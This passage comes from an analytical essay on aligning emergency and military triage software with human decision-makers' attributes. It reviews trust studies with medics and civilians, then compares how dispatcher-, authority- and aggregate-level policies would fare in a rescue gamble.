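| Mistral-7B | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.5% |
| Kaleido (two versions) | 87.5% |

The 87.5% score means 14 correct answers out of 16, from eight scenarios each tested at a high and a low level. A model that ignored the instruction would score 50%. The test is too small to show that a model could follow a dispatcher's risk attitude precisely, and "high" and "low" are much too coarse to specify whether someone would take the gamble at 50% but refuse it at 34%. The instructions can also mix different kinds of caution. In *DecisionFlow* (2025), the instruction for high risk aversion is to minimise uncertainty, which could equally describe ambiguity aversion.

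The programme's trials with people have focused on other attributes. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, measured how strongly people favoured saving the most lives and how much weight they gave to survivors' quality of life. A study of 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics found no significant link between a closer match and greater trust. A further study with revised scenarios found a link for saving the most lives. Cohn and colleagues found one for quality of life only after changing the scoring, which is weaker evidence. They also estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per person for each scenario, many more than they had asked.

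In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), 263 civilians without medical training judged an AI's triage choices. When the AI chose as they had, the odds of a higher trust rating nearly doubled. This could simply mean that people think well of anyone who agrees with them.

The strongest results come from an evaluation of 64 military medical staff, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues report in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They measured how far each person favoured patients from their own unit, favoured patients who were not to blame, put their own safety first, and kept searching for casualties instead of staying with current ones. When participants had to choose, they preferred software matched to them over unmatched software 85% of the time, but the closeness of the match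 explained only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. Kitware, one of the developers, says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that 85% was the target for the programme's second phase. British medics took part in a similar trial in October 2025 and learned only afterwards that the decisions came from AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an account of that trial by the UK defence laboratory Dstl, gives no results.

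These trials measured whether medics would hand over decisions, not whether more patients would survive. A medic who favours their own unit may trust software that does the same, but a wounded person outside that unit has good reason to object. Matching a medic's risk attitude raises the same problem, since the medic's trust doesn't justify the risk to the patient. Matching is easier to justify when patients would otherwise go untreated because one medic can't reach everyone in time. Even then, the service would have to decide which medic's priorities to copy.

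### The rescue case under each approach

The approaches differ much more in the 50% version than in the 34% version. If a share s of dispatchers choose the sure rescue and all handle equally many emergencies, the average results are:

| Who or what sets the attitude | Saved per 100 emergencies, 50% version | Saved per 100 emergencies, 34% version |
|---|---|---|
| Each dispatcher | 150 − 50s | 102 − 2s |
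| Each local authority | 100 or 150 in its area | 100 or 102 in its area |
| Typical judgement | 100 or 150 | 100 or 102 |
| Aggregate policy | 150 | 102 |

It is hard to predict which rescue the typical judgement would favour. Few of Yeo's participants insisted on the sure option when both rescues saved the same number of people on average, so even fewer might insist on it if the gamble saved 50% more people on average. But in Yeo's scenario the captain chose the survivors of the sure rescue by lottery, so nobody had the special claim to help that the person at Accident 1 may have. A regulator would need to test versions with and without a lottery before attributing a preference for the sure rescue to risk aversion.

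A reader of Thoma's shorter essay objected that if people find either rescue acceptable in a single case, copying their judgement doesn't tell the designer which to program. The designer could then choose by comparing the aggregate results. In the 50% version, choosing the gamble would save many more people, and people who accept either rescue wouldn't consider it wrong.

A regulator could also require the gamble only when it would save at least 10% more people on average. The team would then go to Accident 2 in the 50% version and Accident 1 in the 34% version. Compared with the aggregate policy, this rule would save two fewer people per 100 cases on average in the 34% version and the same number in the 50% version. People who think it wrong to abandon a certain rescue for a tiny average gain might accept that loss.

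### What differs from driving

Danger to the rescuers can also change the best choice. Suppose going to Accident 2 exposes each member of a four-person team to a 1% chance of death, while Accident 1 is safe for them. The gamble's average result falls by 0.04 lives, to 1.46 in the 50% version and 0.98 in the 34% version. A risk-neutral system would then choose the sure rescue in the 34% version. This is a sound reason to choose the safer option, but it comes from counting the rescuers' lives rather than from pure risk aversion. Losing the team could also leave later callers without help, which would strengthen that reason.

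Rescuers also have a claim to decide because, unlike dispatchers, they face some of the danger themselves. A crew could have the right to refuse missions above a certain level of danger without setting the risk attitude for every other rescue. The personal safety attribute that McVay and colleagues measured might help a service understand how crews would use that right. But if the software applied it to every decision, a medic's fear for their own safety could affect patients whose treatment posed no danger to the medic.

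The probabilities in rescue work are often rough guesses. If the guesses are right on average, their roughness alone doesn't favour the sure rescue, though someone averse to ambiguity might prefer it.

Estimates that are consistently too hopeful do matter. Suppose that, in a service's records, rescues succeed only 80% as often as dispatchers predict. A gamble estimated at 50% then has a 40% chance of success and still saves 1.2 people on average. But one estimated at 34% has about a 27% chance and saves 0.82 on average, so a risk-neutral service should take the sure rescue. The service should correct the estimates rather than make the software more cautious, because added caution would also change decisions for which the estimates were accurate.

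No real service could confidently identify Thoma's 34% version, because it would need records of about 20,000 similar rescues to distinguish 34% from one third, where the two options tie. In such near-ties, a simple rule that favours the sure rescue would be easier to explain and would do very little harm even if it were wrong.

Each centre also faces few of these choices, but that doesn't make the sure rescue any better for the people waiting. Whether a choice looks like a single event or one of many depends on whether cases are counted by centre or across all centres. Fifty centres with one case a year face as many cases as one centre with 50, and a victim's chance of survival is the same in both. If the centres use the same software, its designer is choosing for all of them. Small numbers do make it harder for a centre to notice that its estimates are wrong, so centres should share their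 records.

Finally, a dispatcher usually has time to overrule the software, which is valuable when the dispatcher has information the software lacks, such as a caller's new report of a spreading fire. But if dispatchers overrule it because they dislike the gamble, survival again depends on who is on duty. Suppose the software always recommends Accident 2 in the 50% version and 30% of dispatchers refuse. The service then saves 135 people per 100 emergencies on average, instead of 150. Because a dispatcher can more easily defend saving one person than saving nobody, overrides would probably make cautious decisions more common, though no better justified.

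Good software may also fail to change what dispatchers do. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier emergency dispatch system that performed impressively in tests but didn't improve human decisions in practice. A service could ask dispatchers to record whether they overruled a recommendation because they had new information or because they considered the risk unacceptable. The new information could improve the software's estimates, and repeated objections to the risk would give the authority a reason to reconsider its policy.
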